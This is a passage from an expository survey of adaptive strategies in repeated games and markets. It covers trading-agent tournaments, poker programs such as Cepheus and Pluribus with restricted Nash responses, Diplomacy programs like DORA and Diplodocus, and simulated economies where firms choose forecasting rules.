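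Chen and Tai tested Kaplan's rule against ten other strategies in a new contest, using the Santa Fe method of assigning values and costs. They ran 1,000 random match-ups of four buyers and four sellers. GD earned the most on average, though the adaptive programs' profits also varied more. In longer runs, they added a program that kept breeding new trading rules from its most profitable old ones. With a pool of 50 rules, it eventually overtook GD, but it needed hundreds of trading days or more to trade well.

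These results do not simply reverse the tournament's. Each match-up lasted at least 1,000 days with the same opponents, values and costs, so the learning programs had stable conditions and plenty of data. By contrast, Cliff's *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* reports that simpler strategies routinely outperformed Adaptive-Aggressive, the strongest published trading program at the time, across more than 3.4 million simulated sessions in which supply and demand kept changing.

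Adaptive-Aggressive had earned that reputation partly by trading against people. In *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) had people trade in the same markets as modified versions of GD and ZIP, and the programs earned about 20% more. The people improved as they got used to the trading software, so part of the gap came from inexperience. De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, ran a similar experiment with newer programs, and Adaptive-Aggressive beat both the people and the other programs. These experiments show that a program can earn more than the people it trades with, but they don't show how much it would earn if every trader used it.

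*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes an analysis in which William Walsh and colleagues calculated what GD, ZIP and Kaplan's rule would each earn in different mixtures of the three. They assumed that traders would gradually switch to whichever was earning more. The population could settle in either of two stable states, depending on where it started. If GD earned slightly more at the expense of the other two, it took over from most starting points.

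A learning program's profits can also shrink when it competes with another trained program. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested programs that earn money by offering to buy and sell at the same time. One of them became profitable through trial and error when it was the only learner in the market. When it competed with an already trained copy, it still improved with practice but never earned as much as before.

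Language models may need less practice than a simple learning rule. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), language models bid in repeated double auctions for electricity, using the results of earlier rounds. Early on, they traded more and produced a larger surplus than a learning rule that mostly repeats the price that has worked best and sometimes tries another. The learning rule took the equivalent of about 40 days to get past its poor start. But surplus is the traders' combined gain, so the comparison doesn't show whether one trader would earn more by using a language model when the neighbours also use one.

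*Cattle Trade* (2026) measures each player separately in a bidding and bargaining game that language models played against simple coded programs. One model scored 1.77 points for each coin it spent and another scored 1.46, while the coded program TrackerAgent scored 1.55. A third model bid aggressively, overpaid for cards it failed to combine into sets, and scored 0.23.

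## Poker and Diplomacy: predicting opponents in very large games

A trader in a double auction can pool everyone's bids and offers into one estimate, because she only needs to know which prices somebody will accept. A poker player has to interpret the bets of one particular opponent, who may play the same cards differently from the previous opponent. Poker also has so many possible situations that, even after a long match, the player will have seen her opponent in very few of them.

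### How programs compute a near-equilibrium strategy

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Two players each get two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. At each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by a fixed amount. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins.

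In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) put the number of decision points in the game at about 14 trillion, even after treating equivalent hands as one. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play only about 61 million hands.

Luck makes it even harder to learn from results. Researchers measure winnings in millibets, or thousandths of a bet, per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand, and a strong player can hope to win about 50. After 1,000 hands, the strong player can expect to be 50 bets ahead, but the standard deviation is about 190 bets, so she will be behind about 40% of the time.

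The usual way to compute a strategy for such a game is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays against itself, starting with random play. At each decision, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than the program's current mixture of actions, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

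For example, suppose the program folds, calls and raises with probability 1/3 each, and that folding would have earned −3, calling 1 and raising 2. It earned 0 on average, so the regrets are −3, 1 and 2. Next time it will call with probability 1/3 and raise with probability 2/3. The other copy adjusts to this in the same way.

As the two copies play more hands, their average regret per hand shrinks towards 0. Suppose it has fallen to e for both, and the first copy has won an average of u per hand. The second copy could not have gained more than e per hand by switching to any fixed strategy, so the first copy's average strategy wins at least u − e against every opponent. By the same reasoning, no strategy wins more than u + e against the second copy's average strategy. The first copy's average strategy is therefore at most 2e worse than an equilibrium strategy. This argument works only in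 two-player zero-sum games.

Bowling and colleagues used a faster version of CFR to build a program called Cepheus. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The best possible opponent can win only 0.986 millibets a hand from Cepheus if the players take turns as dealer, the better seat. After a lifetime of 61 million hands, that opponent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind.

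Unlike an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors, Cepheus also profits from its opponents' mistakes. Bowling and colleagues let website visitors play against it and divided the 821 who played at least 500 hands into five groups by skill. Cepheus won 225 millibets a hand from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest.

But it won little from older poker programs, even though some of them had serious weaknesses. Hyperborean and Polaris, both listed in the table, came from the University of Alberta. The table's figures are in millibets per hand.

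| Program | Loss to the best possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Someone who knew exactly how Hyperborean 2009 played could have won more than 20 times as much from it as Cepheus did. The table also shows that a program's weaknesses can be missed if it is judged only by match results. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than the 2007 and 2008 programs did, but it was much more exploitable than they were.

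### Best responses that fail against other opponents

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tried to win more at poker by modeling each opponent. Computing a best response in the full game was impractical at the time, so they used a simplified version that grouped similar hands together but still had 6.45 billion states.

They typically watched a program play 5 million hands against an opponent that never folded, which forced the program into a wide range of situations. They counted how often the program folded, called and raised in each situation of the simplified game, and assumed it would call wherever they had no observations. They then computed the best response to a player with those frequencies. This applies fictitious play's method of counting and best-responding separately to each situation.

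The best responses did very well against the programs they were designed to beat. One of these programs, A60, played so badly that the best response to it won 2,170 millibets a hand, nearly three times what a player loses by always folding. CFR5, a near-equilibrium program, won only 93 millibets a hand from A60.

The best responses did badly against opponents other than the ones they were designed for. The one designed for A60 lost an average of 472 millibets a hand to the other seven programs. The best responses to the other six modelled programs all lost to A60, even though A60 plays terribly. A best response takes extreme risks wherever they should be profitable against the modelled opponent, and a different opponent may exploit those risks by accident.

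Small differences between opponents also mattered. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same equilibrium-finding method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 millibets a hand against S1239, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' solution, the restricted Nash response, treats the model as only partly reliable. The player assumes that her opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays his best response to her strategy. She then computes an equilibrium of this modified game, which gives her an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

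The rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each makes a simple example. Working out the equilibrium for each p gives three possible strategies:

| Probability p that he follows the model | Her strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | rock, paper and scissors, 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
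| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

Below 2/3, he has enough free moves to bring his overall play back to an even mixture, so she cannot use the model. In the middle range, she mostly plays paper to beat his rocks and adds some rock in case he answers with scissors.

She could also limit her risk by playing paper with probability 1/3 and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. Her worst-case loss would again be 1/3, but she would gain only 1/12 if the model were right, half as much as with the restricted Nash response.

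Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy can earn more against the model than the restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. If one could, it would earn more than the restricted Nash response whenever the opponent followed the model. It would earn at least as much whenever he played freely, because he is already holding the restricted Nash response to its worst case. It would therefore earn more against his overall play, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is a best response to that play.

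The researchers chose p for each poker opponent so that the resulting strategy would lose about 100 millibets a hand in the worst case. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand for five of the seven modelled programs.

| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average against the other seven | Restricted Nash response: against that program | Restricted Nash response: average against the other seven | CFR5 (near-equilibrium) against that program |
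|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the possible winnings against A60 and A80, but still won about six or seven times as much from them as CFR5 did. The restricted response to S1399 gave up almost none of the possible winnings. It also won 105 from the very similar S1239, nearly as much as the one designed for S1239.

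Restricted responses help much less when a player doesn't know which opponent she is facing. CFR5 averaged 56 millibets a hand against all eight programs, including a copy of itself, and most of the restricted responses averaged between 43 and 59. Only the response to A60 was clearly higher, at 78, because it won so much from A60.

A player can try to find out during a match which response works. Johanson and colleagues built a program that chose among four restricted responses over 1,000 hands, increasingly favouring those that had earned the most. Another program did the same with four best responses. Both then played two programs from other developers, which none of the responses had been designed for. The program with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while the one with best responses did poorly. A cautious, restricted response can therefore exploit weaknesses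 that many opponents share, even if it was built from a model of a different opponent.

### How many hands a model needs

Five million hands is far more than most players ever see of one opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested sample sizes from 100 to a million hands. Their opponent was an overly aggressive program, and even a perfect counter-strategy in the simplified game could win only 28 millibets a hand from it.

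Restricted Nash responses need a lot of data. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made them more exploitable and less profitable, so the player would have done better to ignore the opponent and play an equilibrium strategy. Even with a million hands, raising p too far overfitted the responses to the model, so they won more against it but did markedly worse against the real opponent.

The underlying problem is that a single p applies to the whole game, although the player has far more data on some situations than on others. Every hand has a first round of betting, but a particular sequence of raises with particular cards may come up once or never. As in the earlier calculation of when counting beats equal weights, the number of observations of each situation matters more than the total.

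Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response therefore sets the level of trust separately for each situation. In one version, trust rises in proportion to the number of observations and reaches its maximum after ten. If the maximum is 0.9, the player assumes the opponent follows the model with probability 0.9 after ten or more observations of a situation, 0.45 after five, and 0 after none. Wherever she doesn't trust the model, she prepares for the opponent's most damaging play.

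This made small samples safe to use. With 100 or 1,000 hands, the data-biased response won very slightly more than an equilibrium strategy, and it was only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum trust was below 1. It won more as the sample grew, but even with a million hands it won at most about 20 of the possible 28 millibets.

The source of the data also mattered. Restricted Nash responses were useless when the researchers had only watched the opponent play against itself. The opponent avoided many situations in those games, and the method's assumption that it would call in all of them was often wrong. Data-biased responses don't make this assumption, and they still won with this data, though by less.

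Another version of the method sets trust in proportion to n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. The earlier mixture of counts and equal weights uses the same formula to weight observed frequencies. But where data is lacking, that mixture assumes that all the opponent's actions are equally likely, while the data-biased response assumes that the opponent will choose the actions that hurt the player most. Johanson and Bowling prove that this protects a player who isn't sure which prior to use, because it maximizes her expected winnings under the least favourable prior in a broad family, in which s limits how strong a prior can be.

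Real matches are harder than these tests because players who fold don't show their cards, while the researchers could see both players' cards in every hand. Brown and Sandholm concluded in 2019 that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too much data to compete with people except in small games.

Researchers have since tried to make such methods work in larger games. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines an opponent model with a search that looks only a limited number of moves ahead. This lets the program respond to a new strategy during play without solving the whole game beforehand. The method did better than earlier ones against Slumbot, a strong poker program. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) continues this work and still uses the restricted Nash response as its basic model of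 caution.

### Why prediction works in rock-paper-scissors contests

Prediction worked in the rock-paper-scissors contests partly because the game is small. A program that sorts rounds by the opponent's previous move has only three situations to learn, and each comes up about 333 times in a 1,000-round match. Both players' moves are also visible after every round, and luck matters much less than in poker. Random play produces a standard deviation of about 26 points over 1,000 rounds, while Greenberg won an average of 288 points per match.

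The field also included the easily predicted programs that Billings called "dummy bots", but no forecaster stayed in first place for long. According to the International Computer Games Association, Iocaine Powder came only third in the second contest, in 2000.

Weak opponents can make exploitation worthwhile in poker too. Johanson and Bowling report that the two most recent winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition's total-winnings event had lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest programs to finish first. Many of the top programs targeted a weakness their designers expected, an approach that requires no data on the individual opponent.

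### Pluribus: six players and no opponent model

With six players, the minimax guarantee no longer applies and CFR may not lead to an equilibrium, so Brown and Sandholm did not claim that Pluribus plays one. They aimed to build a program that consistently beat strong human players at six-player no-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets.

Pluribus first computed a complete but rough strategy by playing against copies of itself, without any data on human play. This took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud-computing prices of the time. During a game, Pluribus improved on this strategy by looking ahead from its current situation.

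The look-ahead has to stop somewhere, and assuming that everyone then follows one known strategy can make an exploitable plan look good. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock does as well as anything else if the opponent is certain to keep playing each move equally often. Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four strategies from that point on. One is the strategy it computed in advance, and the other three are versions of it, each biased toward folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one of these scores poorly, because an opponent could switch to another.

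Pluribus also avoids giving away its cards through its bets. Before acting, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding and balances its choices across those hands. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet.

Pluribus did not try to learn its opponents' habits. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals kept the same aliases throughout and could study each other's play and the program's. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand,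 with a standard error of 15.

Brown and Sandholm describe 48 as a very high win rate against players of this quality. The margins of error are wide, but a program that only broke even would have had less than a 3% chance of doing so well in the main experiment. The experiments show only that Pluribus could win without adapting to its opponents, and it might have won more if it had adapted.

### Diplomacy and mismatched conventions

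Poker players have few ways to help each other, but Diplomacy is hard to win without help. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins outright by controlling 18. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move, carry another unit across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Researchers have mostly studied the no-press version, in which players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

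If nobody wins outright, each player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of all players' squared numbers. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a single turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned to choose among them entirely by playing against itself. One neural network generates promising orders for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among these orders for the current turn and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. It also looks for better orders by changing those of a few neighbouring units at a time.

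DORA was first tested in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies. It averaged 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But it was still far from an exact equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won about 86% to 90% of the time.

In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended heavily on who else was playing. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it with programs that had learned from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained one of these, DipNet, to imitate people, using more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). SearchBot imitates people in a similar way but adds a one-turn search for an equilibrium. A fourth program trained much like DORA, but it started from human play and kept considering human-like orders during training. Each row of the table shows one program's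 average score against six copies of another.

| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | Program started from human play | 2.2% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run is alone |

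Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the way people play. SearchBot did not do well against six copies of DORA, as it would have if DORA were simply a weak player. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly among copies of each other, so self-play can apparently settle on different equilibria in different runs.

In a simplified example, two allies can take a territory if one attacks and the other supports the attack, and either can play either role. Programs that train together will settle on one arrangement, but programs from separate training runs will agree only half the time. If a successful alliance depends on five such choices, they will agree on all five only once in 32 attempts. The stag hunters had a similar problem when one hunted stag and the other hare.

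### Forecasting human play without copying its mistakes

The remedy was to give the program a forecast of what people normally do. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, developed a program called Diplodocus, which trains against itself but treats departures from human play as costly. A player with this cost maximizes

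expected score − λ × distance from human play

where λ sets how closely the player sticks to human habits. The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) is the expected score from it, the best mixture of actions gives each one a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

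Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, but the second has an expected score 0.1 higher. With λ at 1, a player chooses the better move 11% of the time, about as often as people do. This rises to 23% with λ at 0.1, and to more than 99.9% with λ at 0.01.

Diplodocus models other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ. Some types stick closely to human habits, while others mostly choose what scores best. Diplodocus sets its own λ very low, except on the first turn, when it plays more like a person. It therefore predicts that the others will follow human conventions but doesn't copy their mistakes.

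Bakhtin and colleagues compared two versions of Diplodocus with DORA and BRBot, a program trained to be the best response to an imitation of human play. Diplodocus-High learned from simulated players who stayed fairly close to human habits. Diplodocus-Low learned from a mix of simulated players, including some who barely kept to those habits. The programs first played against a varied set of other programs. Each then played 50 games against six people at a time. The 62 participants knew that one player in each game was a program, but not which one.

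| Program | Trained to play well with | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | itself, close to human habits | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | itself, partly close to human habits | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | an imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | itself, with no human data | 13% | 13% |

The standard errors are about 1 percentage point in the games among programs and 3 to 4 points in the games with people. BRBot and both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA in the games with people, so forecasting human play helped a great deal. Diplodocus's advantage over BRBot in those games could be due to chance, but its advantage in the games among programs was too large to be explained that way.

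Bakhtin and colleagues attribute BRBot's lower scores to problems much like those of the best responses in poker. An imitation of human play makes serious blunders more often than people do, and a best response learns to count on them and overfits to other details of the imitation. Like a restricted Nash response, Diplodocus prepares for a mixture of modelled and more rational play. But the restricted Nash response assumes that any choices the model doesn't dictate will hurt the player, which makes sense in two-player poker. Diplodocus assumes that the other players will try to improve their own scores, so it can still cooperate with them.

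Two features of the tournament make the results among people less certain. The researchers paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion, which may have reduced their incentive to play well, and a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Three expert players judged the programs without knowing which was which, and all chose a Diplodocus version as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

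More recent work uses language models. *DipLLM* (2025) takes an existing one and trains it further to make decisions in Diplomacy. Because language models learn from human writing, they may pick up some human conventions before they play a single game. They may still forecast people poorly, since the models in the guessing contests tended to overrate human players. A model that scores well at Diplomacy would also need testing against different opponents, because DORA's score ranged from 2% to 23% depending on which program held the other six seats. In two-player poker, a language model could win most of its matches and still be as exploitable as Hyperborean 2009, so researchers would have to search for its weaknesses directly.

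## A simulated economy in which every firm forecasts

A Diplomacy player can watch all six opponents, but a firm can't follow the hundreds of other firms whose production and pay affect its sales. It can try to predict its sales from its own past. In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2020) simulated an economy in which 200 firms do this. The firms' forecasts mostly got worse when they used more elaborate methods, which the researchers take as support for Gigerenzer.

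### The economy and the forecasting rules

The 200 firms make consumer goods. The economy also has 50 machine makers, ten banks, a government, a central bank and a fixed supply of workers. In each period, a consumer-goods firm forecasts demand for its product and plans to produce that amount, adjusted to keep a stock equal to 10% of the forecast. If it has too few machines, it orders more, and if it lacks cash, it asks a bank for a loan. It then hires workers, who spend everything they earn. Customers gradually move to firms with lower prices and fewer unfilled orders. Firms that run out of money close, and new ones replace them. The machine makers keep inventing better machines, which changes the firms' costs and therefore their prices.

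A firm that underestimates demand loses customers, and one that overestimates it pays wages for goods it can't sell. Larger forecast errors were correlated with lower profits, weakly across all firms (−0.15) and strongly among those making a loss (−0.76).

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that everyone knows how the economy works and forecasts correctly on average. This is the forecasting counterpart of equilibrium play. Dosi and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because their economy has no rational-expectations equilibrium on which firms could coordinate.

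Suppose a firm sold 100 units two periods ago and 110 last period, when it had forecast 100, and that GDP has just grown by 2%. The rules then give these forecasts:

| Rule | Forecast | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | last period's demand | 110 |
| Adaptive | the last forecast, plus 65% of its error | 106.5 |
| Weak trend | last demand, plus 40% of its latest change | 114 |
| Strong trend | last demand, plus 130% of its latest change | 123 |
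| Anchor and adjustment | last demand, raised by the average of the firm's growth and GDP growth | 116.6 |
| Switching | one of the five rules above, usually one with small recent errors | 106.5 to 123 |
| Recursive least squares | the adaptive rule, with a percentage that the firm estimates itself | 80 to 120 |

The fixed percentages come from laboratory experiments on how people forecast. A firm that uses recursive least squares instead calculates its own percentage every period, choosing the one that would have minimized the sum of squared errors in its past forecasts. It uses at most the 40 most recent observations. Until it has 5, it uses 65%.

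### Accurate forecasts and a healthy economy

Dosi and colleagues ran each version of the economy 50 times for 600 periods. When every firm used the naive rule, the typical forecast was off by about 27%, unemployment averaged 4.7%, and the chance of a crisis, defined as a fall in GDP of more than 3%, was 6.6%. The table shows the results when every firm used one of the other rules. An asterisk marks a difference from the naive rule that could be due to chance.

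| Rule | Squared forecast error | Unemployment | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 0.96* | 1.30* | 0.61 |
| Weak trend | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.05* |
| Strong trend | 7.73 | 2.34 | 3.08 |
| Anchor and adjustment | 1.32 | 0.89* | 1.78 |
| Switching | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Least squares | 7.53 | 4.55 | 1.62 |

No rule produced significantly better forecasts than the naive one. Least squares did almost as badly as the strong trend rule and raised unemployment to about 21%. Even choosing among rules by their past accuracy made forecasts worse than not choosing.

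But the economy sometimes did better when forecasts were worse. When firms switched between rules, unemployment fell by 60% and crises became about a quarter less likely. The weak trend rule also reduced unemployment. Dosi and colleagues suggest that this rule captures the economy's tendency to keep growing. They also cite the economist Frank Knight's argument that overoptimistic firms help the economy grow by investing more than they otherwise would. A government might therefore prefer firms to use a rule that the firms would reject as inaccurate.

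### One forecaster and many

Firms' forecasts help determine the demand they are trying to predict. When firms expect higher sales, they hire more people and order more machines, the workers spend their wages, and sales rise. The reverse happens when firms expect lower sales, and bankruptcies worsen the decline because they leave banks with less to lend. A rule that works well while few firms use it can therefore fail once it becomes common.

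Suppose, for example, that demand for each firm's product equals the firms' average forecast, plus half of any increase in that forecast since the previous period. The first part comes from the wages of people who make the product, and the second from the wages of people who build new machines. Sales are steady at 100 until a chance event raises them to 110 in period 1.

| | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
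|---|---|---|---|
| All firms naive: sales | 115 | 117.5 | 118.8 |
| Error of the naive firms | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Error of a single firm that adds half of the latest change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All firms add half of the latest change: sales | 122.5 | 135.6 | 148.9 |
| Error of all firms | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

The first firm to adopt the trend-following rule makes perfect forecasts. Once all firms follow it, sales grow faster than the rule predicts, and every firm's errors are larger than when all used the naive rule. The firms are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that returned to the naive rule alone would have an even larger error, 12.5 in period 2.

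Dosi and colleagues likewise write that a more sophisticated method may benefit a single firm while all the others are naive, but that the economy does worse when every firm uses it. They add that such methods spread quickly, so firms may see only the disappointing result and return to simpler rules.

Their simulations support the claim about many forecasters much better than the claim about one. In the least-squares economy, 79% of firms were old enough to use least squares. Their average squared error was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for the young firms that still used the fixed adaptive rule. The least-squares firms also made forecasting harder for the young firms, whose error would have been 0.07 if every firm had used the adaptive rule. When the researchers required 30 observations instead of 5 before a firm could use least squares, the share of firms using it fell to 20%. Both groups then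 forecast better, and output and employment became more stable.

Dosi and colleagues did not report a test with just one least-squares firm, but least squares did badly even when only some firms used it. In one test, each firm that was old enough had an even chance of adopting least squares or keeping the adaptive rule. The least-squares firms earned less. Of the 10% of firms with the smallest market shares, 97% used least squares.

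### Why least squares failed

A shortage of data doesn't explain the errors, since they grew as firms used more observations. Dosi and colleagues say the errors arose because a linear method can't capture a complex, nonlinear economy. This is not fully convincing, because the adaptive rule is just as linear, and firms using least squares only had to find a percentage that worked as well as 65%.

Firms with longer records arrived at more similar estimates but made worse forecasts, so high variance, the usual weakness of flexible methods in Gigerenzer's account, doesn't fully explain the poor forecasts either. Long records may include data from before a major change in the economy, or firms with similar estimates may overreact in the same direction at the same time. These tests can't separate the two explanations.

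Structural breaks, or sudden changes in how the economy behaves, seem to be part of the problem. When Dosi and colleagues made innovations smaller and rarer, the least-squares firms' squared error fell, but only from 0.69 to 0.58. In another version, firms checked for breaks by testing whether the relationship they were estimating had changed between the first and second halves of their last 24 observations. They found a break 25% of the time and used the adaptive rule whenever they did. This more than halved the average error in the economy. Compared with an economy in which all firms used the adaptive rule, however, the error was still 3.5 times as large and unemployment was about twice as high.

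### What firms chose

Dosi and colleagues also let firms choose between the two methods by comparing each method's squared errors in the previous period. Firms chose the adaptive rule 56% of the time and least squares the rest of the time. They conclude that firms "overwhelmingly" choose heuristics, but 56% is a modest majority.

They report the results relative to the least-squares economy. Multiplying these ratios by those between the least-squares and adaptive economies gives a comparison with firms that all use the adaptive rule:

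| How firms use least squares | Squared forecast error | Unemployment | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (all adaptive) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whenever they have enough data | 7.85 | 3.49 | 2.66 |
| If it was more accurate last period | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unless its squared error was over 20% larger | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Unless its squared error was over twice as large | 3.37 | 2.36 | 0.75 |
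| Unless they find a structural break | 3.52 | 1.97 | 1.21 |

Firms that dropped least squares as soon as it did clearly worse than the adaptive rule had about half the squared error of firms that never used least squares. Dosi and colleagues don't say whether this difference is statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that the danger is in relying on least squares regardless of how it performs. Iocaine Powder had a similar safeguard in rock-paper-scissors, where it played whichever of its strategies had the best record.

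### When accuracy costs money

Forecasts in this economy are free. Hommes and Brock (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, studied a much simpler market where firms can use a naive forecast for free or pay for an accurate one. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, explains the model step by step. The model describes goods such as corn or hogs, which take time to produce, so farmers must decide how much to produce before they know the price.

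Suppose that buyers want 150 − p units per farmer at a price of p, and that a farmer who expects a price of e produces 2e units at a total cost of e². If everyone expects the right price, it is 50. If everyone expects last period's price to continue, then

new price = 150 − 2 × last price

When the price is slightly above 50, farmers produce too much, and the next price falls below 50 by twice as much. They then produce too little, and the price overshoots again. With these numbers, the profit a farmer gains from an accurate forecast equals the square of the naive forecast's error. Suppose the accurate forecast costs 1,200 per period and the price starts at 51.

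| Period | Naive forecast | Price | Profit with naive forecast | Profit with accurate forecast, before paying for it | Gain from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 48 | 2,295 | 2,304 | 9 |
| 3 | 48 | 54 | 2,880 | 2,916 | 36 |
| 4 | 54 | 42 | 1,620 | 1,764 | 144 |
| 5 | 42 | 66 | 3,780 | 4,356 | 576 |
| 6 | 66 | 18 | −1,980 | 324 | 2,304 |

For the first few periods, the accurate forecast isn't worth the 1,200 it costs. In period 6 it would have been, so all the farmers buy it for period 7, and the market price returns to 50. The naive forecast for period 7 would have been 18. That error of 32 would have cost a farmer 1,024, which is less than the accurate forecast costs, so everyone goes back to the naive rule. The market price then stays at 50, but even a small change in demand would restart the swings.

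The market is stable only if enough farmers buy the accurate forecast. If a share n of them buy it, each deviation of the price from 50 is 2(1 − n)/(1 + 2n) times as large as the one before, in the opposite direction, so deviations shrink if more than a quarter of the farmers buy it. But when the price is near 50, the naive forecast is almost as good, so a farmer does better to use it and let others pay, which Hommes calls free riding. If the accurate forecast were free, the two would be equally attractive near 50, so half the farmers would use each and the price would settle.

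In the example, all the farmers switch as soon as it pays. Hommes and Brock's model also allows for slower or less consistent switching:

share who buy the accurate forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (gain − cost)))

β measures how strongly farmers respond to differences in profit. If β is 0, half of them always buy. Near a price of 50, buying gains them almost nothing, so the share who buy falls as β rises. In the example, it drops below a quarter once β × cost exceeds about 1.1, and the price of 50 becomes unstable. The market therefore becomes less stable as farmers get better at choosing the forecast that was most profitable last time. When β is high but not infinite, a few farmers always make the less profitable choice, so the price returns close to 50 but not exactly to it. Hommes and Brock show that prices can then move chaotically, never settling into a regular pattern, even without outside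 disturbances.

Accurate forecasts thus steady this market, while least-squares forecasts destabilised Dosi and colleagues' economy. One reason is that the feedback runs in opposite directions. Farmers who expect a high price produce more, which lowers the price, whereas firms that expect high demand hire more, which raises demand. The number-guessing games with substitutes and complements differed in a similar way. The forecasts are also based on very different information, since the accurate one takes account of the whole market, including how many farmers are naive, but a least-squares firm has only its own record.

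### Would farmers with more foresight calm the market?

Farmers in the original model choose a forecasting method by looking at last period's profits, so they react only after the naive forecast has failed. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, let farmers anticipate the profits from each method instead, which made the price swings smaller. With immediate switching, the largest possible gap between the highest and lowest price in the example above would fall from 92 to 46. Prices also alternated between two values instead of moving chaotically. But the steady price was still unstable, because farmers near it still had no reason to pay for the rational forecast. When the naive farmers could only estimate their future profits roughly, small chaotic swings sometimes remained.

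Adding more simple rules can stabilise the price where foresight could not. In one simulation by Brock and colleagues, the price settled when farmers could also use free rules that repeat the price from two, three, four and five periods before. Farmers who rely on different past prices produce about as much in total as if they all used an average of those prices. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, had already found that a free adaptive rule can stabilise the market if it gives enough weight to older prices.

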